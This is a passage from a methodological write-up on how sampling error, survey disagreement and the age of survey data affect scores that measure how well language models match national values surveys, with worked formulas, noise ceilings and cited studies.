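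| Australia | 1,829 | 1.21 | 1,512 | 2.5 |
| Sweden | 1,001 | 1.50 | 667 | 3.8 |
| Italy | 1,007 | 2.18 | 462 | 4.6 |
| Kenya | 1,049 | 2.44 | 430 | 4.7 |
| India | 3,545 | 3.20 | 1,108 | 2.9 |

India had nearly twice as many interviews as Australia but a larger margin of error. Pew had interviewed extra people in mainly Muslim districts and then given their answers less weight, which makes the national figure less precise. These margins apply to a share of 50 percent. Using a single design effect per country is also a simplification, because neighbours may be much more alike on religion than on happiness.

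A survey like the Swedish one, with 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, might include a question with a scale from 1 to 10. If the answers have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is $3/\sqrt{667} = 0.116$, and the 95 percent margin is 0.23 points either way. A standard deviation of 3 is realistic. For the World Values Survey question on the importance of God, Czolgowski and Iyasele report means of 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, with standard deviations of about 2.5, 3.3 and 3.4. The gap between Americans and the Chinese is far too large to be sampling error, but the gap of 0.3 between Americans and Slovaks is about as large as sampling error could produce.

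### Why a perfect model scores below 1

Sampling error can make a survey mean too high or too low, so errors on different questions partly cancel out. Errors in a distance between distributions don't cancel in this way. If a model's probabilities match the population exactly, the true distance is 0, and sampling error can only increase the measured distance.

For the Jensen-Shannon distance, the size of this bias is easy to derive. Let $P_i$ be the population's share for option *i*, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the sample's share and $P_i$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the quantity under the square root in the distance formula. If the differences are small, it is approximately

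$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{P_i}$$

In a simple random sample, the expected value of $\delta_i^2$ is $P_i(1-P_i)/n$. Each option therefore contributes $(1-P_i)/(8n)$, and since the shares of all *k* options add up to 1, the total is

$$E[\mathrm{JSD}] \approx \frac{k-1}{8n}$$

This result is in natural-log units, and *n* should be the effective sample size.

A second derivation gives the same answer. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, write the divergence as the entropy of the midpoint between two distributions minus the average of their own entropies. Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the options, and it tends to be lower in a sample than in the population. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites the classical result that this shortfall is about $(k-1)/(2n)$. The divergence subtracts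 half of the sample's entropy, so the shortfall adds $(k-1)/(4n)$ to it. The midpoint differs from the population by half as much as the sample does, so its entropy falls short by a quarter as much, which subtracts $(k-1)/(8n)$ and leaves a total of $(k-1)/(8n)$.

With ten options and an effective size of 667, the expected divergence is 0.0017. The distance is its square root, 0.041, so a perfect model would score about 0.96. With 50 respondents it would score about 0.85. The formula given earlier for Durmus and colleagues' score uses base-2 logarithms, which multiply every distance by 1.2 and lower these scores to 0.95 and 0.82.

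The table shows how quickly precision declines as samples get smaller. The margin for a mean assumes a standard deviation of 3, and the Wasserstein column assumes answers spread evenly over ten options.

| Effective size | Margin for a mean, 1-to-10 scale | Margin for a 50% share, in points | Perfect score, Jensen-Shannon (natural log) | Perfect score, Jensen-Shannon (base 2) | Perfect score, Wasserstein |
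|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 667 | 0.23 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.34 | 5.7 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 9.8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 13.9 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Sampling error lowers the Wasserstein score less because chance differences between neighbouring options count for only one step out of nine. But its scores also vary less between countries, and a loss of 0.05 would be nearly half the range of DeepSeek-R1's scores across countries in Liu and colleagues' study.

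Averaging over more questions makes the average more stable but doesn't remove the bias, because every question's distance is too large. The bias is smaller for questions with fewer options. With four options and an effective sample size of 667, a perfect model would lose about 0.03 in base-2 units.

The formula is least reliable when very few people choose some of the options. In China, 52 percent of respondents gave the lowest score for the importance of God, so in a sample of 50 the other nine options would have fewer than three people each on average. An option with one expected respondent adds about a third more to the divergence than the formula predicts, while an option that almost nobody chooses adds less. Taking the square root causes a smaller error in the other direction, because with ten options the average distance is about 3 percent smaller than the square root of the average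 divergence. A fixed list of options avoids a problem that Shade and Altmann found with word frequencies, where there are always more rare words to discover and the bias of the standard divergence shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*.

More importantly, the formula applies to a perfect model, whose true distance is zero. If the true distance is 0.30, sampling error with an effective size of 667 raises it only to about 0.303, so adding 0.04 to every model's score would be wrong. The formula also requires the model's probabilities to be known. Estimating them from 100 repeated answers adds a second term, $(k-1)/(8 \times 100)$, which is larger than the survey's term for any national sample of normal size.

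### Split-half reliability and the noise ceiling

Sampling error has a different effect on scores that use correlations. It blurs the pattern across countries and usually pulls the correlation towards zero. To estimate how much, researchers can split each country's respondents at random into two halves, compute every country's mean in each half, and correlate the two sets of means. The result is the split-half reliability. Since each half contains only half of the respondents, it understates the reliability of the full sample, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

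$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the halves correlate at *r* = 0.68, the reliability *R* of the full sample is 0.81. This means that 81 percent of the variance in the countries' measured means reflects real differences, and 19 percent is sampling noise.

Reliability depends on how much countries differ as well as on how many people answer. If countries' true means on a question have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability is 0.997 with a standard error of 0.116 in each country and 0.96 with 50 respondents per country. If the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, those figures fall to 0.87 and 0.33. A sample of 50 people per country may therefore be enough for a question about God, on which countries differ a lot, but nearly useless for one on which they hardly differ.

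The noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach, is the square root of the reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares image models with human ratings, takes this rule from classical test theory. A reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.90. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite earlier work showing that researchers often mistake the reliability itself for the ceiling. This sets the ceiling too low and makes a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

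A survey of Baltimore shows how easily this can happen. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 new questions before 1,161 residents answered them. They then tested whether the model ranked the questions correctly, for example by how much the answers of full-time workers and unemployed people would differ. On this comparison, the model's rank correlation with the human results was 0.57. Two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.55, which the paper's table labels the ceiling. But the formulas above, which hold only roughly for rank correlations, put the ceiling for the full sample at about 0.84, so the model had considerable room for improvement.

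The ceiling also makes it possible to correct an observed correlation for noise. If the survey has a reliability of $R_h$ and the model's repeated answers a reliability of $R_m$, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{R_h R_m}}$$

Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, uses it to check whether noise could explain the weak correlations it found between models. With a denominator of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as about 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise couldn't explain them.

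The method counts only differences between the two halves as noise. Maier and colleagues point out that noise shared between repeated measurements inflates every ceiling estimate they examined, because the calculation counts it as signal. In a survey, both halves share the same translation and the same missing provinces, and often the same villages and interviewers. A survey can therefore have a reliability of 0.99 and still be seriously biased. The ceiling also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the survey's. A model that had memorised published survey results would reproduce their sampling errors, and could score above the ceiling.

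### The everyday-norms study

Few studies of cultural alignment have corrected their results for sampling error. One that did is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). Its baseline is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. The questionnaire combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a party or a bus ride. Respondents rated how appropriate each of the 150 combinations was on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

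This was a convenience sample. Collaborators at 125 sites recruited people through email, social media and survey organisations, and nearly all respondents took part online. On average, 70 percent of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. Not everyone rated every scenario. The median cell, meaning one scenario in one society, contains 54 ratings, and the smallest contains one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 54 ratings has a margin of error of 0.4 points, which is considerable on a scale five points long.

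Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario in every society, then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for each estimate five times and averaged the answers. The most relevant measures here are the spread ratio and the cross-cultural correlation. The spread ratio is the variation between societies in the model's estimates divided by the variation in the human means, so a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The cross-cultural correlation measures how well the model identifies which societies are more permissive about a given scenario.

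To correct for noise, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half and calculated the reliability of each scenario's means. The average ceiling was 0.90, which implies that about a fifth of the measured variance between societies was sampling noise. They did the same with the models' repeated answers.

| Model | Spread ratio, before | Spread ratio, after | Correlation, before | Correlation, after | Reliability of the model's answers |
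|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The correction to the spread ratio accounts only for noise in the survey data. Sampling noise makes societies look more different than they are, so even a perfect model would have had an uncorrected ratio of about 0.9. The correction to the correlations also accounts for noise in the models' answers, which is why GPT-5.4's correlation rose the most. Dividing its 0.24 by the survey's ceiling alone gives about 0.27, and most of the remaining increase to 0.33 comes from correcting for inconsistency in its own answers. The full correction moves GPT-5.4 from slightly behind GPT-5 to slightly ahead.

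Even so, noise explains only a small part of the models' poor results. After correction, the models show only about half of the real differences between societies, and their correlations remain far below 1. Removing cells with fewer than 20 ratings, which left no data for seven societies, changed the correlations by at most 0.02 and the spread ratios by at most 0.04. The models' estimates were also less accurate for less developed societies, whose human means tended to be noisier, but adjusting for this noise hardly weakened the pattern.

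The large share of students is also a problem because a model might have lost points for correctly estimating the views of the general public. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 in the 54 societies that had enough student ratings. When they asked GPT-5 for the views of university students, its estimates changed noticeably, but their average correlation with the students' own ratings was only 0.30. With the general prompt, the average correlation was 0.28 with both the students' ratings and those of the full sample.

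The means for students and for the full sample correlated at 0.98, but students make up most of the full sample, so the two sets of means largely come from the same people. The comparison can't show how older or less educated people would have answered, because the survey reached few of them. A better check compares the societies' results on three values questions from the same survey with results from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The correlations were 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The convenience samples therefore capture much of the pattern across countries, at least on broad values. However, the gap between these correlations and 1 may well exceed the loss from sampling noise, and the correction for attenuation does not remove this gap.

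### Which uses are safe?

National averages over many questions are the safest use of these surveys. In Baltimore, the order of the 22 questions by mean answer was almost the same in both halves of the sample, with a correlation of 0.98. Averaging also makes a country's result more precise, but the gain is limited because the same people answer every question. If answers to ten questions correlate at 0.2 on average, averaging them reduces the standard error in the worked case from 0.116 to 0.061, whereas using an independent sample for each question would reduce it to 0.037.

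At this level, the models' own errors are usually larger than the sampling error. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with people from the United Kingdom, Argentina, the United States and China on 15 World Values Survey questions, and found that small samples of real people came closer to the full human results than the models did. The models differed from the human average by a statistically significant amount in 94.4 percent of the 90 comparisons. But large samples can make even small differences significant, so this percentage doesn't measure how wrong the models were.

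A single survey question is reliable enough only if the differences being studied are much larger than the margin of error. With a margin of 0.23 points, a national mean can support the claim that a model is two points too secular for a country, but not the claim that it is 0.2 points too secular.

Sampling error is much larger for small subgroups. Czolgowski and Iyasele scored models against groups with as few as 10 respondents, using only the question about God. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing each group's respondents 1,000 times and recalculating the Wasserstein distance. The 95 percent interval was about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300, on a scale from 0 to 1. They sensibly used the lower end of the interval to pick the worst-matched groups, to avoid singling any out by chance. But their bootstrap treats respondents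 as a simple random sample, so it probably understates the uncertainty, and it doesn't remove the upward bias of the distance.

Small national subsamples have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used 80 respondents per country. At that size, the margin of error for a mean on a ten-point scale is about 0.66 points, and even a perfect model would score only 0.88 on a ten-option question by the Jensen-Shannon measure in natural-log units. Researchers who need to limit model queries can avoid part of this error by still using all the human data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) ran its models on a small sample of respondents but always calculated the human distributions from the full dataset.

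Differences between subgroups are the least reliable, because they include the error of both groups and may be small. In Baltimore, conservatives and liberals differed by an average of 0.15 standard deviations on the new questions. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of such a difference would be 0.10. The two halves of the sample therefore agreed poorly on which questions divided the groups most, with a correlation of 0.35. A model's failure to predict that order is weak evidence against the model.

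## Do two surveys of the same country agree?

A second survey by a separate team can reveal errors that both halves of a single survey share, provided that the second team didn't make the same mistakes. Suppose that two surveys each measure the percentage of people who call themselves very happy. Each result is the true figure plus an error that both surveys share, a bias *b* of the survey's own, and a sampling error *e*. Subtracting one result from the other removes the true figure and the shared error:

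$$y_A - y_B = (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The margin of error covers only *e*. If the gap is much larger than sampling error allows, at least one of the surveys is biased. If the two biases are unrelated and have a typical size of $\tau$, a gap of *d* gives a rough estimate of it:

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{d^2 - SE_A^2 - SE_B^2}{2}}$$

For example, a gap of 6 points between two surveys with standard errors of 1.5 points each implies a typical bias of about 4 points. Including this bias would widen each survey's margin of error from 2.9 to about 8.4 points. A single pair of surveys can be misleading, so the estimate needs many questions and countries. It also tends to be too low, because it leaves out any error that both surveys share.

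### The ten countries with two surveys

Ten countries took part in both the 2017 EVS and the latest WVS wave. The dates below come from the GESIS fieldwork table, except for the Armenian WVS, where that table is wrong.

| Country | EVS interviews | WVS interviews | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Oct 2017–Apr 2018 | Oct 2017–Mar 2018 | EVS also collected answers online and by post |
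| Romania | Feb–May 2018 | Nov 2017–Apr 2018 | None in mode |
| Russia | Nov–Dec 2017 | Nov–Dec 2017 | None in mode; same fieldwork company |
| Ukraine | Nov 2020 | Jul–Aug 2020 | EVS on paper, WVS on computer |
| Serbia | Nov–Dec 2018 | May–Jul 2017 | None in mode |
| Armenia | Feb–Apr 2018 | May–Jun 2021 | EVS on paper, WVS on computer |
| Great Britain | Feb–Jul 2018 | Mar–Sep 2022 | WVS mixed in-person, online and postal answers |
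| Netherlands | Aug 2017–Feb 2018 | Jan 2022 | WVS online only |
| Slovakia | Sep–Dec 2017 | Jan–Feb 2022 | WVS in Slovak only, EVS also in Hungarian |
| Czechia | Sep–Dec 2017 | Feb–May 2022 | EVS partly on paper |

Germany and Romania offer the best comparisons, because interviewers for both surveys visited people in overlapping months. In the last four countries, the surveys are about four years apart, so a difference in their results could reflect real change, including the effects of the pandemic. In Slovakia, a difference could also come from the languages offered. The European Values Study (2020) required a translation for every language spoken by at least 5 percent of the population, while the WVS set the threshold at 15 percent, and Slovakia's Hungarian speakers fall between the two.

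Armenia shows why the documentation needs checking before two surveys are compared. The Armenian codebook from the World Values Survey (2022) dates all 1,223 WVS interviews to May and June 2021. GESIS gives identical dates in early 2018 for the WVS and the EVS, while the IHSN catalogue lists five days in June 2018 and a postal questionnaire for the WVS. The codebook is the most credible source because it tabulates the date recorded for each interview. Different organisations also did the fieldwork, InterRating for the EVS and CRRC-Armenia for the WVS, so the surveys didn't share interviews, despite the identical dates in GESIS. A researcher who relied on those dates would mistake any change in the three years between the surveys, which included the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, for survey error.

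The Armenian codebook also lists 21.8 percent of respondents as illiterate, although almost every adult in Armenia can read. This is probably an interviewing or coding mistake, which a margin of error does not account for.

It is harder to tell whether the two Russian surveys interviewed different people. Both began on 7 November 2017 and ended within four days of each other. LCSR, a social research laboratory at Russia's Higher School of Economics, announced the start of both together and hired one company, CESSI, to do the interviewing. The EVS file has 1,825 respondents, according to GESIS's *EVS 2017 (ZA7500)*, and the WVS file has 1,810. The files therefore can't be identical, but many of the same people could be in both, and the WVS sample description doesn't mention the EVS. Anyone with both files could look for these people by matching region, age, sex and answers to the common questions.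 Without that check, close agreement between the surveys would be weak evidence of accuracy. Even if they interviewed different people, CESSI's practices could have affected both sets of results.

### How happy are Germans?

The table below compares the two German surveys' published figures for the happiness question used in the Inglehart-Welzel map. The question asks people whether, taking all things together, they are very happy, quite happy, not very happy or not at all happy. The EVS figures cover 2,178 people interviewed in person and come from *European/World Values Survey (2021)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, a Dutch archive of happiness research. The WVS figures cover 1,528 people and come from IHSN. The percentages exclude missing answers. The last column gives the gap between the surveys that sampling error alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time, assuming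 a design effect of 1.5 in both.

| Answer | EVS | WVS | Gap, in points | 95% limit for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 23.0% | 27.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Quite happy | 63.2% | 61.4% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Not very happy | 12.3% | 9.8% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Not at all happy | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Germans reported being happier in the WVS. The gap for "very happy" is larger than sampling error would normally produce, unless the design effect was above about 2.7, which is high for a European survey. The formula above gives a typical bias of 3.1 points for this answer, but that exaggerates the problem because "very happy" has the largest gap of the four answers. Averaging the squared gaps over all four gives 1.7 points.

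Weighting may explain part of the gap, because IHSN publishes unweighted counts and the Dutch archive doesn't state whether its figures are weighted. Question order may also matter. The happiness question comes near the start of the EVS interview but is question 46 in the WVS, after questions about children, unwelcome neighbours and working mothers. Neither survey is obviously more accurate.

Under Durmus and colleagues' formula, a model that reproduced the German WVS answers perfectly would score about 0.95 against the German EVS on this question. If the surveys differed only by sampling error, the expected score would be about 0.97. The difference is small, but both surveys asked a simple question in a rich country during the same months.

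Some questions in the common core are worded differently in the two surveys. For life satisfaction, the archive's entry for the German EVS gives a ten-point scale from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", while the World Database of Happiness gives the ends of the Russian WVS scale as "completely dissatisfied" and "completely satisfied". The stronger labels may discourage people from choosing 1 or 10. The German mean of 7.64 and the Russian mean of 6.58 therefore come from slightly different questions, and anyone who uses the joint file as a baseline will be combining answers to both.

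### Religion in 17 countries

Aizpurua, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *Exploring the feasibility of ex-post harmonisation of religiosity items*. To find out whether researchers could pool the EVS and the ESS, they compared the 2017 EVS with the 2018–2019 ESS in 17 European countries. They chose four questions about religion that were nearly the same in both surveys and rated each pair on 17 features, such as the wording, the answer options and the layout of the cards shown to respondents.

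Aizpurua and colleagues measured disagreement with Duncan's dissimilarity index, the share of respondents in one survey who would have to change their answer to make the two distributions match. For a yes-or-no question, the index is the gap between the two percentages, so 0.26 means a gap of 26 percentage points. They treated values up to about 0.10 as similar.

| Question | Features that matched | Countries with similar answers | Largest index |
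|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a religious denomination | 100% | 9 of 17 | 0.26 (Finland) |
| Ever belonged (asked only of people who don't now) | 100% | 5 of 17 | 0.62 (Finland) |
| Attends religious services | 94% | 12 of 17 | 0.15 (Estonia) |
| Prays | 88% | 9 of 17 | 0.27 (Montenegro) |

Sampling error accounts for some of this. With an effective sample size of 800 in each survey, two percentages would rarely differ by more than 5 points by chance. An index for a question with seven options would average about 0.05 by chance if people used all options equally. Sampling error is larger for people who don't currently belong to a denomination, because that group is small in some countries. But it is still far too small to explain a gap of 26 points in Finland or 22 points in Sweden and Denmark.

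A subtle difference in wording is a likely cause in these three countries. The EVS asks people whether they belong to a religious denomination, while the ESS asks whether they consider themselves to belong to one. Many Finns, Swedes and Danes are registered members of the national Lutheran church but aren't religious, and they could truthfully answer yes to the EVS and no to the ESS. This fits the general pattern that the EVS found more members than the ESS. If so, neither survey is wrong about Finland, but whether a model is "too religious" for Finns could depend on which survey is used as the baseline. The rating of 17 features did not capture this difference, since it scored the two questions as a perfect match. Wording is a less obvious explanation for Serbia, where the gap was 21 points.

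Aizpurua and colleagues point to differences in fieldwork instead. They ranked the countries by how closely the two surveys matched in timing, sampling method, sample size and response rate, and concluded that the surveys disagreed more where their methods differed more. Their results support this only weakly. In Germany, Norway and Slovenia, where the methods were most alike, 5 of the 12 comparisons (42 percent) had an index above 0.10, compared with 15 of 32 (47 percent) in the eight countries with the least similar methods. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the different aspects of method, and that with so many tests some differences will be due to chance.

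The surveys agreed more on how answers were related to other characteristics than on the answers themselves. Aizpurua and colleagues correlated each religion question with age, sex, education and paid work, and in most cases with how religious people said they were. By their criteria, 275 of the 323 correlations were consistent between the surveys. This test was fairly easy to pass, because most of the correlations were weak and any pair with overlapping confidence intervals was accepted. Still, the result suggests that a second survey is more likely to confirm a pattern, such as women praying more than men, than an exact figure, such as the share of people who pray every day. Alignment scores based on percentages or distances depend on the exact figures, which are less reproducible.

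The broad differences between countries also appeared in both surveys. Poland had the most members of a denomination in each, and Estonia the fewest. Aizpurua and colleagues note that two countries in the same survey often differed more than two surveys of the same country. A model that gave Estonia's figures for Poland would therefore score badly against either survey, but if several models were all within a few points of the Polish figures, their ranking might depend on which survey was used.

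According to Aizpurua and colleagues, a 2020 project by Biolcati and co-workers combined church attendance figures from the WVS, the International Social Survey Programme, the EVS, the ESS and the Eurobarometer, and found them consistent. The better agreement may come from a simpler measure. The project converted each answer into a probability of attending at least once a week, so it didn't matter much whether someone who rarely goes to church chose "only on special holy days" or "less often". Attendance was also the question on which the EVS and the ESS agreed best. If the simpler measure did help, a score that uses only the share of weekly churchgoers should depend less on the choice of survey than a Jensen-Shannon distance over all the answer options.

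### What a second survey can miss

Agreement between the EVS and the WVS is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two unrelated projects. The European Values Study's *Collaboration with WVS* puts the overlap between their questionnaires at about 70 percent, and the two organisations coordinated the design. If a shared question is confusing, respondents in both surveys will misunderstand it in the same way. People who never answer the door to interviewers are missing from both, and someone who hides an unpopular opinion from one interviewer will probably hide it from another. Comparing the two surveys can't reveal these shared errors, however large they are.

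The pairs are also a poor guide to surveys outside Europe. All 17 countries in the religion study are in Europe, as are nine of the ten with both an EVS and a WVS survey. The tenth, Armenia, is on Europe's edge. Most of these countries have long experience with such surveys, and many have a good register of people or addresses. The 2017 EVS also banned replacing people who refused or were out, while the WVS allowed it in places such as Myanmar. Even so, the European teams didn't always follow the rules. Half of the 32 countries whose plans the EVS could assess aimed for a smaller effective sample than it required. In Romania, some interviewers spoke Hungarian with respondents although the only Hungarian translation was of the 2008 questionnaire.

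Among the studies discussed so far, the closest to a second measurement outside Europe is Eriksson and colleagues' check of their mostly student samples against the WVS and the EVS. That check cannot separate survey error from real differences between students and the general public. Pew's polls cover many of the same countries as the WVS but share few identically worded questions with it. The surveys with the most serious known gaps, such as India's Hindi-only sample, therefore have no close counterpart to show how far off they are.

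## How quickly do the survey answers go out of date?

A survey describes a country only at the time of the interviews. As of December 2026, the Bolivian answers in the latest WVS wave are nearly ten years old and the Indian ones about three and a half. A wave's official dates don't always show when the interviews took place. According to *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), the wave 6 file, officially from 2010–2014, contains surveys from as late as 2016. Hofstede's IBM questionnaires date from around 1970. How much a survey's age matters depends on how fast the answers change, which differs greatly between questions and countries.

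### Why a national average changes

Between two surveys, some adults die or emigrate, while others come of age or arrive from abroad. If newcomers replace a share *r* of the adult population and its size stays the same, the change in the national average is

$$\bar y_2 - \bar y_1 = (1-r)(s_2 - s_1) + r\,(y_{\text{in}} - y_{\text{out}})$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average answers in the first and second surveys among people who were there for both, $y_{\text{in}}$ is the average among the newcomers, and $y_{\text{out}}$ is the average among those they replaced. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly 15 percent of a stable adult population is replaced in a decade. If 70 percent of the newcomers find divorce justifiable, compared with 40 percent of the people they replaced, national acceptance rises by 4.5 percentage points in ten years even if nobody changes their mind.

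Generational replacement is therefore slow. It can't move a percentage by more than *r*, so a larger change means that people changed their answers or the survey changed. Acceptance of homosexuality in many Western countries is the standard example of a fast change, because older generations became more accepting too.

Most value surveys interview different people each time, so they don't directly show who changed their mind. Researchers can compare people born in the same years across surveys, but re-interviewing the same people is better, and the Dutch WVS team is doing this. Boukes's *World Value Survey*, a page about the project, lists interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026 that let researchers compare the same person's answers over time.

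People may also change their answers only temporarily, in response to a war, an economic crisis or a pandemic. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites several Soviet successor states that moved towards survival and traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. Two surveys aren't enough to tell a temporary change from a lasting one, and a third helps only if it is done after the shock has passed.

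Most wave 7 surveys took place before 2020, and so before the pandemic, but 2020 was the main interview year for at least seven of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, including Canada, Singapore and Vietnam. Britain's survey followed in 2022, "in the immediate aftermath of Covid-19", according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The pandemic could therefore explain part of any difference between Germany's results from 2017–18 and Britain's from 2022, because it may have changed people's answers or who was willing to let an interviewer in. A model that matches the German results better than the British ones has not necessarily learned more about Germany than about Britain.

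### Fast and slow questions

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models know how attitudes have changed, has the broadest figures on the speed of change. It uses 408 questions that the WVS or the ISSP asked repeatedly between 1985 and 2022, and compares an older and a newer survey of the same country, which gives 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. It measures the change in each pair with the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 to 1.

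About 25 percent of the pairs changed by 0.03 or less, 53 percent by between 0.03 and 0.10, and 21 percent by 0.10 or more. Some pairs span a few years and others several decades, so these are not annual rates. Small changes may also be survey error. On happiness, the two German surveys from the same months differ by 0.027 on this measure, just under the 0.03 limit that Saha and colleagues set for a "stable" pair.

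Some changes are far too large for generational replacement to explain. In Bangladesh, the share who considered army rule a good way to govern rose from 6.8 percent in 1996 to 39.0 percent in 2018, a distance of 0.25. In France, agreement that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 46.5 percent in 2010 to 17.4 percent in 2020. That drop of 29 points in a decade is about twice the most that generational replacement could produce. But some of it may come from the French ISSP samples, which did badly on the couples test described earlier.

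In Greece, the answers to some questions have changed quickly and others slowly. *World Values Survey: Values and beliefs of Greeks in 2025* (diaNEOsis, 2026) compares the country's new WVS survey of 1,200 people with its 2017 survey. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis ran both surveys.

| Question | 2017 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the European Union | Not given | Not given | +25 points |
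| Military government is a good thing | 5.8% | 14.5% | +8.7 points |
| A strong leader free of parliament and elections is a good thing | 9.0% | 17.7% | +8.7 points |
| Society should improve gradually through reforms | 62.8% | 55.0% | −7.8 points |
| Control over one's own life (average, out of 10) | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| How democratically the country is governed (average, out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.6 | +0.2 |
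| Very or fairly happy | About 70% | About 70% | Little change |

Even if newcomers had replaced an eighth of Greek adults, and all of them trusted the EU while none of the people they replaced did, trust would have risen by only 12.5 points. Most of the increase must have another cause. diaNEOsis suggests that trust was recovering from the debt crisis, which was still unfolding in 2017. If so, the 2017 baseline was unusually low, and a model that gave a more typical level of trust would have lost points for it.

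Part of the change could also come from how the answers were collected, because the 2025 survey combined household interviews with an online panel. A stable average can hide a change in who answers. Greeks' average position on the left–right scale stayed about the same, but the share who declined to place themselves on it rose from 1.2 to 11.2 percent.

Scores based only on the most common answer are a poor way to detect change. Among the pairs that Saha and colleagues counted as changed, 68.2 percent had the same most common answer in both years. In Bangladesh, for example, "very bad" remained the most common answer about army rule even though its share fell from 70.1 to 38.9 percent.

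Countries also change at different speeds, so an old baseline can misstate the distances between them. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used WVS data from 1981 to 2022 and found that national values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. If this has continued since the last wave, a model that gets today's gap between Sweden and Jordan right will seem to exaggerate it when scored against that wave.

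### The paths of 40 countries

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models reproduce such changes. They used four WVS waves, with interviews from about 1999 to 2023, and chose the 40 countries that took part in at least three of them, including wave 7. This gave 134 surveys, which they call country-waves. They placed each one on a version of the Inglehart-Welzel map built from the usual ten indicators. They standardised the answers and averaged them with equal weights instead of using component scores, so their distances aren't comparable with those of Tao and colleagues. On this map, countries are on average 0.40 from the centre.

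Sampling error makes countries appear to move even when their values don't. With an effective sample of 800 and modest correlations between the items, the standard error on each axis would be about 0.02, and an unchanged country would appear to move about 0.035 between two surveys. Over three surveys in 12 years, the total apparent movement would be about 0.06 per decade. The measured total was 0.072 per decade for Colombia, 0.086 for the Philippines and 0.119 for Russia. Much of the movement measured for Colombia and the Philippines could therefore be noise.

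To describe the shape of a path, Daryani and colleagues divided the direct distance between its ends by its total length:

$$\text{straightness} = \frac{\text{distance from first to last position}}{\text{sum of the steps between surveys}}$$

A country that moves 0.2 in one direction and then 0.1 back has a straightness of 0.33, which is its net movement of 0.1 divided by its total path of 0.3. They estimated the uncertainty of each country's straightness with a bootstrap of 2,000 draws. They counted a country as stable if its path was less than 0.13 per decade. Among the rest, they called a country "directional" if the whole 95 percent interval for its straightness was above 0.7, and a "reversal" if the whole interval was below 0.5.

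Four countries were stable, ten were directional, seven were candidates for a reversal, and 19 were unclassified. Vietnam, one of the seven, was moved to the unclassified group because a second set of value indices showed it moving in an almost straight line. That left half of the 40 countries unclassified, including the United States, China, Mexico and Nigeria. The United States had four surveys with 7,277 respondents in total, which was not enough to establish whether its path was straight or bent.

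The bootstrap ignores clustering, as it does in Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, so it probably understates the uncertainty in these classifications. The classifications also depend on the threshold for stability. If it were 0.16 instead of 0.13, Japan would count as stable instead of as a reversal.

A bootstrap can't detect changes in the fieldwork either. India, one of the six confirmed reversals, changed direction at the 2012 survey. The next survey, in 2023, was conducted only in Hindi, so some of India's apparent return to earlier values may come from interviewing a different part of the population.

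### Which year do the models resemble?

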